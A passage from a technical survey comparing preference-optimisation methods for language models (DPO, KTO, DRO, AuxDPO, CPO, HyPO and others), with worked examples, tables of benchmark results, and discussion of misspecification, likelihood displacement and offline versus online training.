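The last prompt is paired with the first answer, so a question about an oak table might be paired with a soup recipe. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching answers because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples, which makes their log-ratios unusually large.

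The estimate is flawed. All prompts in the batch share it, although the policy may have changed a lot on one prompt and not at all on another. It also relies on log-ratios for answers that the policy would hardly ever write. Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate, but the estimate can still be too low because training may make bad answers less likely after any prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that a person's own reference point would also be biased, since people give too much weight to answers they have recently judged.

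Even an exact $z_0$ could not replace a learned value. Suppose every answer to an easy question gets a thumbs-up, and another model wrote the rated answers. No answer is better than any other, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. DRO can fit these ratings by raising $V(x)$ without changing the policy. KTO has no such term, so it makes the other model's answers more likely.

KTO's loss also has a different optimum. If 73 per cent of people call an answer good, the average loss keeps falling as the answer's score rises, whereas a logistic loss like DPO's would be lowest at a score of 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage. They prove that DPO's optimal policy can favour an answer that most people reject if the reference policy gives it a high enough probability, and that a KTO update moves towards the majority's choice. But the penalised objective requires the policy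 to favour the rejected answer in such cases, as in the oak-table example, so the two methods have different goals.

### How much the estimate matters

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO without a reference point by setting $z_0$ to zero. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, after splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. The figures are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

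| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |

The reference point adds about 4 points on each test, but KTO beats DPO even without it, so most of KTO's lead here must come from something else. Replacing KTO's loss with a logarithmic one like DPO's lowered the GSM8K score to 42.5, so the shape of the loss probably matters more than the estimate of $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting $z_0$ to zero when the reference model has already learned to imitate the good answers.

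Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on the same dataset, using older T5 language models, with another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. DRO's answers won 63.4 per cent of the time with 770 million parameters and 57.5 per cent with 3 billion. DRO had the advantage of using the dataset's numerical scores directly, while KTO received only whether each score was above the batch average. The dataset could also contain several answers to the same prompt, which makes the prompt's value easier to learn than it would be from ordinary user ratings.

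A better test of the value term compared only variants of DRO. With a separate value for each prompt, the trained model beat its starting point in 76.6 per cent of comparisons, against 72.1 per cent with one value for the whole batch. Prompt-specific values therefore help, but a single value gave most of the improvement. Sharing one network between the policy and the value lowered the win rate much more, to 55.5 per cent.

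### When prompt-specific offsets do harm

The value term is an *offset*, an amount that raises or lowers the scores of all answers to one prompt. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, studied what happens when a loss makes the policy deal with offsets by itself. They compared two kinds of loss on the same preference pairs. A *pairwise* loss such as DPO's depends only on the winner's score minus the loser's. A *pointwise* loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down separately, for example

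$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-s(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is the score. Adding 5 to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but makes this one much worse. A pointwise loss therefore also trains the model to remove the offset from each prompt.

Their controlled experiment isolates this effect. Each of 2,000 examples had a prompt, represented by a random number between 0 and 1, and two answers with random qualities, which the researchers centred to sum to zero. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to both qualities whenever the prompt was below 0.5. A small neural network received the prompt and the resulting quality of one answer, and had to give the better answer the higher score. The network had between one and eight hidden units, and the researchers repeated every setting 1,000 times.

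Without bias, winners lie above zero and losers below it, so the same scoring rule works for both pairwise and pointwise losses. Adding the bias puts even the losers at low-numbered prompts between 0.4 and 0.9, above many winners at other prompts. A network trained with a pairwise loss doesn't have to learn the bias, because any score that rises with quality ranks each pair correctly. With a pointwise loss, the network must also learn which prompts have the 0.9 bias and subtract it, which uses some of its few hidden units.

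Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that offsets matter most when a model is large enough to learn to remove them but too small to also learn the difficult comparisons. The model learns to do neither when the task is very hard for it, and both when the task is easy. They found a similar pattern in language models after tuning four pairwise and four pointwise losses separately. The table shows the range of scores within each group.

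| Model and test | Pairwise losses | Pointwise losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries, win rate | 90.2–91.6 | 87.2–92.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard, win rate | 19.0–21.5 | 13.5–17.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics, per cent correct | 28.9–30.2 | 28.4–29.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics, per cent correct | 31.5–32.8 | 30.8–31.0 |

The results for pairwise and pointwise losses overlap on the easy summaries and for the smaller mathematics model, but every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one in the other two cases. The language-model results show that the gap exists, but the evidence that offsets explain it comes mainly from the small network. The study covers only fixed datasets, and Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing offsets can sometimes be useful.

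These results seem to conflict with KTO's large lead over DPO, since KTO also scores each answer separately, but KTO was not among the eight losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also mostly used DPO's default learning rate for every method, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best settings for each. Unlike the pointwise losses in the latter study, DRO has a network for the offset, so its policy need not use capacity to remove it. When pairs of answers are available, a pairwise loss avoids the problem without an extra network.

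### Estimating the partition function itself

Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, interpret KTO's $z_0$ as an assumption about how often the answers to a prompt are good, and propose learning this frequency from the labels. A network $g(x)$ estimates the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ is correct. In one version of their method, PIPA-M, this probability is a partition function. To see why, let an answer's reward be $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability of being correct. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is that probability, and

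$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid x,y)=P(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

The partition function is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt, and the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct. PIPA-M trains the policy and $g$ together so that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,g(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ predicts whether an answer is correct. In practice it does this at every token, so $g$ estimates the chance of success from each partial answer. A second version, PIPA-N, assumes that the reference policy is the distribution of wrong answers, so $g$ is no longer a partition function.

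Wang, Li and Liu report improvements of 3 to 10 per cent on GSM8K and MATH over existing methods, including DPO and KTO. We cannot infer from these gains how accurate $g$ is, because KTO also improved on DPO while using a reference point that its inventors knew was biased.

For a single prompt, one can estimate $Z(x)$ without a network by sampling answers from the reference policy and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. The accuracy depends on how rare good answers are. In the oak-table example with $\beta=1$, 16 samples give a typical error of 13 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$ the error is about 50 per cent, because nearly all of $Z$ comes from the soap answers, which make up a fifth of the samples. If the reference policy solves a mathematics problem 1 per cent of the time, 16 attempts will all fail in 85 per cent of cases, and the estimate of $Z$ will be zero.

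In a longer task, sampling would mean returning to each state and continuing from it many times. This is simple for a language model but much harder for a robot, which would have to undo physical changes such as a knocked-over glass.

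## The view that a separate reward model should be kept

All the direct methods so far train a policy or a Q-function instead of fitting a reward model. Defenders of two-stage RLHF object to this substitution. It is exact if the policy can take any form, as the derivation of DPO assumes, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can express only some policies. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then make a policy worse, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

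### Two ways to choose the best available policy

If a network can express only some policies, then only some rewards are available as implicit rewards, and the true reward is usually not one of them. This is *misspecification*. DPO picks the available reward whose predictions come closest to people's choices. For answers $i$ and $j$ to one prompt,

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{i,j}n_{ij}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{r^*}(i\succ j)\,\|\,P_r(i\succ j)\big)$$

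where $\mathcal R$ is the set of available implicit rewards, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times people compared the two answers. If the true reward is available, it fits every pair perfectly and the counts $n_{ij}$ make no difference. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and it fits the pairs that people compared often at the expense of the rest.

Two-stage RLHF searches the available policies for the one with the highest penalised return. The reference policy is one of the candidates, and its penalty is zero. So if the reward model is accurate and the search succeeds, the policy it finds will have an expected reward at least as high as the reference policy's, which DPO doesn't guarantee.

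### Three answers and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues' example has one prompt and three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each answer has probability one third. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third.

The first answer's reward is 1 higher than the third's, and the difference between their implicit rewards is $\beta\theta$. If $\beta=10$ and people compare only these two answers, DPO therefore sets $\theta=0.1$. But raising $\theta$ to 0.1 also lowers the probability of the second answer, the best one, from 0.333 to 0.301, and the expected reward drops from 2 to about 1.968.

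Optimising the reward directly would move $\theta$ the other way. Near the start, raising $\theta$ shifts probability from the second answer to the first and leaves the third almost unchanged. Since the second answer has a reward 1 higher than the first, the expected reward changes by about $-\theta/3$. The penalty is about $\beta\theta^2/3$, so the best $\theta$ is close to $-1/(2\beta)=-0.05$. The table shows the results of fitting DPO to different mixtures of comparisons.

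| Comparisons | $\theta$ | Probability of the best answer | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| First and third only | 0.100 | 0.301 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| First and second only | −0.050 | 0.350 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
| Second and third only | −0.200 | 0.402 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.043 | 0.348 | 2.015 | 2.008 |
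| Direct optimisation of the true reward | −0.053 | 0.351 | 2.018 | 2.009 |

With an even mixture of comparisons, DPO does almost as well as possible. If the other two pairs are equally common, it moves the policy in the wrong direction only when more than about 65 per cent of the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The mistake loses more reward when the penalty is smaller. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO trained on the same lopsided data gives the first answer nearly every time, for a reward of 2, while direct optimisation gives the second answer nearly every time, for a reward of 3.

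A reward model also needs some of the other comparisons. If nobody had compared the second answer with anything, no method could identify it as the best. But a reward model with a separate score for each answer needs only enough comparisons to estimate all three scores. After that, the proportions of the different comparisons no longer matter, whereas for DPO they matter even with unlimited data.

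The example is deliberately extreme. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis also assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to its reference and lets them treat the set of implicit rewards as flat. In practice, $\beta$ is often much smaller (0.1 is common). The example does not need this approximation, because its implicit rewards are exactly proportional to $\theta$ up to a shared constant.

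### Extra variables that absorb the mismatch

The same analysis suggests a repair. When $\beta$ is large, the change that two-stage RLHF makes to the parameters depends only on the average

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

taken over prompts as well as answers. We can add an amount $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward of each answer without affecting the final policy, provided that replacing $r$ with $\delta$ makes this average zero. Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, uses this freedom. It explains people's choices by the implicit reward plus $\delta$ and learns both together. The policy no longer has to account for the part of the reward that it cannot express.

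In the three-answer example, $\delta$ must be the same for the first two answers, since $\theta$ shifts probability between them. The true rewards then split as

$$(2,\,3,\,1)=(-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)+(2.5,\ 2.5,\ 1)$$

The first part is an implicit reward with $\beta\theta=-0.5$, which gives $\theta=-0.05$, and $\delta$ accounts for the rest. This works for any mixture of comparisons that includes enough pairs to determine all three rewards. Without the condition on $\delta$, the extra variables could fit every preference by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing.

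For a language model, AuxDPO adds two numbers per comparison, one for each answer. Training enforces the condition with a penalty, one batch at a time. Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each, after training it on either similar questions or UltraFeedback's general conversations. IPO and DPOP are two other variants of DPO. The figures are percentages of correct answers. Before this training, the model scored 25.37.

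| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from MMLU-Pro | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |

A separate evaluation measured how often the model gave the better of two answers a higher score. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, test and training data. Its lead was larger when training could change only a small part of the network, as one would expect if limited capacity caused DPO's errors.

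The theory fits a fully trainable network less well. The condition on $\delta$ imposes one equation for each of the model's billions of parameters, while a dataset with tens of thousands of comparisons has only about a hundred thousand unknowns. In general, only $\delta=0$ satisfies them all, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO, so its gains must then come from enforcing the condition loosely. Such a network also has enough parameters to fit every answer in its training data, so any misspecification concerns answers it has not seen. Because the experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, they show only that AuxDPO improves on DPO.

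### A reference policy that favours the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection, which does not depend on the size of the network. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for the optimal policy, this requires

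$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The oak-table example fails this test. The reference policy recommends soap 20 per cent of the time and bleach 80 per cent, so the left side is about −1.386, while the right side is −1 when $\beta=1$. Yang and colleagues claim that in such cases DPO only improves the preferred answer's odds relative to the reference policy. The loss can keep falling while the worse answer remains more likely.

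This is true of DPO, but it also follows from the penalty, since the optimal policy in the oak-table example still favours bleach. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendices that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever answer the optimal policy favours, and that RLHF also favours the rejected answer when the condition fails. They call this the right trade-off for RLHF but a pathology for DPO.

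Their proof that the objectives differ uses two different assumptions about the data. They show that the methods agree when the condition holds by assuming that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so the worse answer sometimes wins. But to show that the methods disagree when it fails, they count only comparisons in which the better answer wins. With such one-sided data, raising the winner's probability always lowers DPO's loss, whether or not the condition holds. They also assume RLHF has the true reward. If a reward model were fitted to the same one-sided data, it would have no finite best scores, because widening the gap between the two answers would always improve the fit.

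The speed of training can differ. DPO's gradient weight for a pair falls as the winner's likelihood relative to the loser rises above its starting value, even if the winner is still less likely than the loser. Yang and colleagues found that their condition failed for 45.5 per cent of the pairs in a preference dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta=0.1$. The log-ratios on the left side of the condition had a standard deviation of about 47. If a winner's log-probability starts 47 below the loser's, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.009 by the time the two are equally likely.

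However, the reward differences divided by $\beta$ averaged only 0.20, so the penalised objective requires the policy to raise a typical winner by 0.20, not by 47. Many of these violations may also have little to do with quality. Each additional token lowers the total probability of an answer, so a winner can be less likely than the loser because it is longer.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

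Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making winners more likely than losers. In the resulting loss, the winner's implicit reward must exceed the loser's by an extra margin,

$$m=\kappa\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bonus. In the oak-table example, soap becomes the likelier answer once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.062. At $\kappa=0.25$, the policy recommends it 76 per cent of the time. But under the original penalised objective this policy scores only 0.03, compared with 0.2 for the untrained reference policy and 0.295 for the optimum. CPO therefore has a different goal from RLHF. Someone who shares that goal could also use ordinary DPO with a smaller $\beta$.

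The margin is hard to apply literally to long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability one half, then $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is about $10^{30}$. A margin of that size would give every pair the maximum gradient weight throughout training, so the formula needs rescaling for answers of ordinary length.

In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO nevertheless had a win rate of 32.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, against 28.9 for DPO and 30.0 for SimPO. Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference policy worse by training it to imitate rejected answers from part of the dataset, then ran both methods on the remaining comparisons. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, another test of general requests.

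| Share of data used to spoil the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30 per cent | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40 per cent | 16.0 | 24.3 |

CPO clearly recovers better from a bad starting point. But the comparison again left out two-stage RLHF, which in theory the same penalty would also hold back. Another test casts doubt on the explanation for CPO's success. Yang and colleagues ran DPO with every negative log-ratio of the reference policy replaced by zero, which removes the condition they blame. With the original, unspoiled reference, this version won 23.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.0 per cent for CPO, so CPO's margin must also help in some other way.

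### Reward models have limits too

Defenders of DPO can reply that a reward model is also a network with a limited number of parameters. In the three-answer example, suppose the reward model can only give the answers scores of the form $c$, $-c$ and 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, it learns $c=1$. The best policy for these scores has $\theta=0.1$, which is the same mistake DPO makes. In general, if the reward model can express the same rewards as the policy's log-ratios, perfect training leads both methods to the same policy.

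Two-stage RLHF can also do worse than DPO when its reward model is restricted. If the policy can now take any form but the reward model has the same restriction as before, two-stage RLHF still gets an expected reward of 1.968. With enough comparisons of every pair, DPO learns the optimal policy, whose expected reward is 2.067. Which method does better therefore depends on which network is more restricted.

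| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can take any form | Both reach the optimum | DPO wins |
| Policy is restricted | Two-stage RLHF wins | Either may win, and they tie if the restrictions match |

Errors in the reward model can also do more harm in two-stage RLHF, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gopalan and colleagues list countermeasures against this exploitation among the engineering work that two-stage RLHF requires, along with controlling answer length, reducing noise in the updates and tuning sensitive settings. DPO does not search for high-scoring answers during training, but this doesn't make its implicit reward any more accurate, as the decline in DPO's summaries under wide beam search showed.

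### When raters disagree

Neither method can fully represent the preferences of people who want different things. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that raters belong to several groups, each with its own reward, and aim to maximise the average reward across groups. In one example, three groups of equal size rate summaries of different lengths.

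| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but people choose it over each alternative 50.3 per cent of the time. This happens because $\sigma$ is curved, as in the gamble. A reward model could avoid this error only if the data identified each rater's group. If the labels are anonymous, DPO and a reward model both rank the medium summary first, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward.

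The mixture of comparisons then affects reward models too. With unlimited data, both methods rank each answer by how often it beats the alternatives sampled for comparison, so changing the sample can change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 306 of the questions, some change in how often each option appeared would alter the ranking. Two-stage RLHF thus loses its advantage in the three-answer example if the raters are divided enough.

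Labels from every group make it possible to learn the right policy directly. Suppose that one person from each group judges every pair, and training keeps only the unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours one summary over the other are the product of the groups' odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their reward differences. For a medium summary against a long one, this sum is $-3+1+1=-1$, and unanimous verdicts correctly favour the long summary 73 per cent of the time. But the three people agree on only about 9 per cent of these comparisons, and training discards the rest.

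Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three groups. A loss that depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the policy and its reference cannot both use the disagreements and guarantee finding the optimal policy. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons for DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning.

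They also measured how well each method ranks answers. They relabelled a dialogue dataset using three imaginary groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts, and trained Llama-3-8B on it. When each pair had one label from a randomly chosen group, a reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, while DPO's implicit reward agreed on 67.4 per cent. Unanimous labels raised these figures to 93.9 and 71.7 per cent, a much smaller difference than the one between the two methods. But a preference based on length is unusually easy for a reward model to learn, and the test did not measure the quality of the answers a policy would produce.

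### Judging and generating

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) defends two-stage training on the grounds that judging may be easier to learn than generating. For instance, checking a completed sudoku takes a few simple rules and is much easier than filling one in.

The multi-step derivation suggests why this could matter for long tasks. Suppose a robot has to put a glass on a shelf. A reward model only needs to detect whether the glass is standing there at the end. But the correct log-ratio for each movement is $(Q^*-V^*)/\beta$, which depends on everything that may follow, such as whether a slightly loose grip will make the glass slip ten seconds later. A few hundred comparisons might be enough to learn what a successful result looks like but not the value of every movement. Reinforcement learning can estimate those values by trial and error, which requires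 more computation instead of more human judgments.

Reinforcement learning adds no information about what people want, so this argument depends on the reward being simpler than the policy. A separate reward model helps less when good behaviour is easy to produce, such as continuing a film review in a positive tone, the task on which DPO beat PPO in 2023. It also helps little if the reward is as complicated as the policy, as it might be for a subtle writing style.

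### What the comparisons between methods show

Direct comparisons of the two approaches give mixed results. The best evidence for two-stage RLHF in language models is the success of Xu and colleagues' carefully tuned PPO, but neither approach was consistently better on simulated robots.

None of these experiments varied the capacity of the policy and the reward model separately, as a test of the misspecification argument would require. PPO's lead over DPO could also come from a difference in training data, since PPO trains on answers that the current policy has just written, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set.

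## Whether fixed comparisons suffice or fresh attempts are needed

DPO normally trains *offline*, on a fixed set of comparisons, many of them between answers that other models or people wrote. In *online* training, such as the second stage of RLHF, the policy keeps producing new attempts and learns from them. Offline and online training would differ even if every term in DPO's derivation cancelled. Much of the dispute over them began with the odd observation that DPO often makes the preferred answers less likely.

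### How both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can decrease even when both log-ratios fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further. Suppose a reference policy has three answers to the question about the oak table, and people prefer the soap answer to the vinegar answer. With $\beta=1$, two very different policies fit that preference equally well.

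| Policy | Soap | Vinegar | Bleach | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| First trained policy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Second trained policy | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

If every answer had its own parameter, training would lead to something like the first policy. Each step would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's and leave the other scores unchanged, so the winner would always become more likely. But a language model computes all its answers from the same parameters, so a change meant for one pair also affects other answers.

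In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the fall in the winners' probability *likelihood displacement* and trace it to this sharing. As a simplified example, suppose a model places "Yes" at −1 on a scale of negativity, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2, and training can only change how strongly the model favours negative answers. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to shift the model towards less negative answers, which helps "Yes" most of all.

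| Shift away from the negative end | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and had them answer in one token whether they agreed. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to the same word with different capitalization or spacing.

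### An average that can only fall

Rafailov and colleagues argue in the token-level paper that some decline is unavoidable. If we average the implicit reward over actions drawn from the reference policy, we get

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

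At the start of training the two policies are the same, so the average is zero. A KL divergence is never negative, so any change in the policy pushes the average below zero. In the original oak-table example, which had only bleach and soap, it falls to −0.095 at the optimal policy.

The decline could come entirely from the losers, without the winners' average falling. But developers often train the reference policy to imitate the winners. If it imitates them well, the winners are typical samples from the reference policy, and their own average has to fall.

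Rafailov and colleagues' measurements fit this account. When they first trained Pythia-2.8B by imitation, the implicit rewards of both winners and losers declined during DPO while the gap between them grew. Without that step, the winners' implicit rewards stayed above zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both winners and losers also dropped sharply on held-out test data.

A preferred answer should become less likely if its reward is below its prompt's soft value, even though it beats a worse answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar correction within a single training step, which raises an answer's probability if its true win rate is higher than the current policy implies.

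Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example in which the best answer is missing from the data (they are a different group from the one that developed ETO). Take three answers with rewards 1, 5.5 and 10, where people compare only the first two. If the model represents the second answer as halfway between the others, learning that it beats the first by 4.5 implies that the third beats it by another 4.5. DPO then makes both compared answers less likely and the unseen one more likely, as it should. (The paper prints the rewards in the opposite order, which would make the unseen answer the worst.)

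A simulation with 100 answers described by 16 shared features confirmed this. When each answer had its own parameter instead, DPO still moved probability to unseen answers, but regardless of their quality. So whether this displacement helps depends on how well the model generalises.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues also found a case where the lost probability went to dangerous answers. They used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge preferred refusals. Since the models already refused most requests, over 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

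The models had written these answers themselves, so training on a policy's own attempts does not prevent displacement. The trouble came from pairs that were too similar. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the winner and the loser, the score is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

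Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement, while pairs with low scores made the winning answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted displacement. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates. DPO on human-labelled answers from a variety of other models also avoided the problem, although those answers were less like what the trained model would write.

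This could matter for long tasks, where two attempts at the same task may differ in only a few decisions, but Razin and colleagues tested single answers.

### What a fixed dataset leaves open

A dataset *covers* a policy if it contains enough of everything the policy might do. Song and colleagues study the case where the compared answers come from the reference policy. *Global coverage* means that some number $C$ satisfies

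$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every possible policy and every answer. A policy could put all its probability on any one answer, so the reference policy must give each answer a probability of at least $1/C$. There are about $10^{94}$ answers of twenty tokens, so $C$ has to be at least that large.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the reference policy's answers. For two-stage RLHF, $C$ only has to hold for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. This condition is weaker than DPO's, but $C$ may still be large.

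The difference arises because the two methods apply the penalty to different answers. The original oak-table example could include a third answer, sanding the table down to bare wood, which the reference policy gives once in a million times and which nobody has compared with any other answer. A policy that recommends sanding 50 per cent of the time, bleach 29.8 per cent and soap 20.2 per cent has the same DPO loss as the optimal policy, because the ratio of soap to bleach is the same. Under the RLHF objective, this policy would incur a penalty of about 6.3, while the soap answer's reward is only 1. Reinforcement learning draws answers from the current policy, so sanding would come up half the time and the penalty would apply.

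Song and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the reference policy never gives a particular answer, DPO can end up with an infinite penalty even when its implicit rewards are nearly correct for all the other answers.

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) is a proposed repair that needs fresh answers but no fresh judgments. It trains on the same fixed comparisons as DPO and adds a KL penalty, which it estimates from the current policy's answers. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

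| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

Part of the benefit of online training therefore comes from the penalty alone. HyPO's win rates were still below PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

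### Why long tasks are harder to cover

Song and colleagues treat a complete answer as one action, which makes it hard to see how quickly coverage worsens with length. If a policy is 1.1 times as likely as the reference to take each action in a 100-step trajectory, it is about 13,800 times as likely to produce the whole trajectory.

Mistakes also lead to situations that the data do not contain. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance at each step of doing something absent from its data, such as gripping a glass too low, and never returns to a familiar state afterwards. On average, it spends about half a step outside the data in a 10-step task and 37 steps in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long has about seventy times as many unfamiliar steps. The comparisons influence what the policy does in those states only through the network's generalisation from other states.

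The convergence theorem for Contrastive Preference Learning avoids this problem by assuming that the data include comparisons of all possible segments. Online training instead collects data in the states that the current policy reaches. If the robot starts gripping glasses too low, the next batch of attempts will include some in which it drops a glass and some in which it recovers.

### A research agent trained offline

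The best recent case for fixed data comes from agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters without online reinforcement learning. They first had it imitate about 33,000 successful trajectories, most of them from proprietary models. The agent then attempted each training task several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. The researchers paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst and kept the pairs in which the better attempt had a strictly higher score, which left about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

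The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on six tests. WebExplorer is an agent of the same size that another group trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Test | OffSeeker, imitation only | OffSeeker, with DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
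| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three tests, so offline training can produce a competitive agent at this size. Imitation produced most of the performance, and DPO then added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. In a separate test of context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3 on GAIA and 30.0 on the Chinese BrowseComp. These scores exceed its main results by more than DPO's gains, so small differences between agents may depend on the test conditions.

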